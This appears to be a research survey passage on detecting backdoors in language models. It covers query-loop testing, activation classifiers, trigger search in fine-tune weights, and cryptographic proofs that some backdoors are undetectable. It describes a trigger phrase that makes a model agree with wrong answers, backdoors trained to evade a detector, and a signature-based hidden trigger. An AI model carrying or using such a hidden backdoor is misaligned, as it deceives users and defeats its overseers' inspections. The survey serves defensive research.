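An inspector who can only query a model can feed its outputs back to it as new prompts and check whether it eventually produces the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method found a trigger in 2.16% of steps across six models, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 steps on clean models, both when a model used words related to the trigger in a harmless context. If the steps were independent, running 100 steps per model would expose 89%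 of the backdoored models and wrongly flag 16% of the clean ones.

Detecting that a backdoor is active may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers applied to a model's activations have detected when the model was about to misbehave, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99 in controlled tests. Such a classifier has to run while the model is in use, as RevPRAG does, and may fail on other kinds of model or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade it.

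### Finding a trigger in the weights alone

All these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for the trigger without running the model. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone has trained further for their own purpose. The inspector needs the original model and about five clean models that other people fine-tuned from it.

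Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's shows what the fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, the method computes how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. Since ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, it then compares the result with the clean models:

z = (suspect's value − clean average) / clean standard deviation

If a token has a value of 2.8 in the suspect model and averages 2.0 across the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 8. The method reports the token with the highest z-score. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

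The method identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a separate test, it flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Results from small models may not carry over to the models companies use. Khilar tested no models much larger than a billion parameters. He cites a detector of poisoned add-on weights whose area under the ROC curve fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter ones. TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

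### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors if some widely used cryptographic assumptions are true. An inspection is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. Buying the classifier for `save_memory` from an outside provider carries a similar risk.

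The paper contains separate results for an inspector who can only query the model and one who can also read its weights.

| | Inspector who can only query | Inspector who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Models based on random Fourier features, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| What the inspector can't do efficiently | Find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
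| Assumption | Nobody can forge the digital signatures | Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve |

The proof for inspectors who can only query the model uses digital signatures. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, gives the answer the attacker wants. An inspector can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so every test they run gives the normal answer. Even someone who has seen several successful triggers can't make a new one. The proof doesn't cover an inspector who reads the weights and might find the part that checks signatures.

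The result for visible weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. A random Fourier feature model passes the input through many randomly chosen wave functions and learns only how to combine their outputs. The attacker uses the correct training data and procedure and tampers only with the random choices. Distinguishing the tampered choices from untampered ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof for the ReLU networks, which are simple neural networks, relies on a different problem, sparse PCA.

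Language models and the embedding models in current retrieval systems are much deeper than the networks covered by the 2022 proofs for visible weights, so those proofs don't apply to them. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to some image models and to a class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the inspector. All these proofs concern attackers who construct the weights or control the randomness of training, which someone who only publishes poisoned web pages can't do.

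The theorem therefore shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47. But a scan that finds nothing can't prove that a model is clean, especially if the person who trained it is the suspected attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, for example by having the customer supply the random numbers and requiring the provider to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. This takes the provider considerably more work than ordinary training.

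*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for backdoors planted through poisoned data. It considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of their examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn this way. The defender's error rate is at most the larger of the attacker's rates of missed triggers and false activations.

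In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them. An investigation after an attack might provide examples, but an operator checking a newly downloaded model would usually have none.
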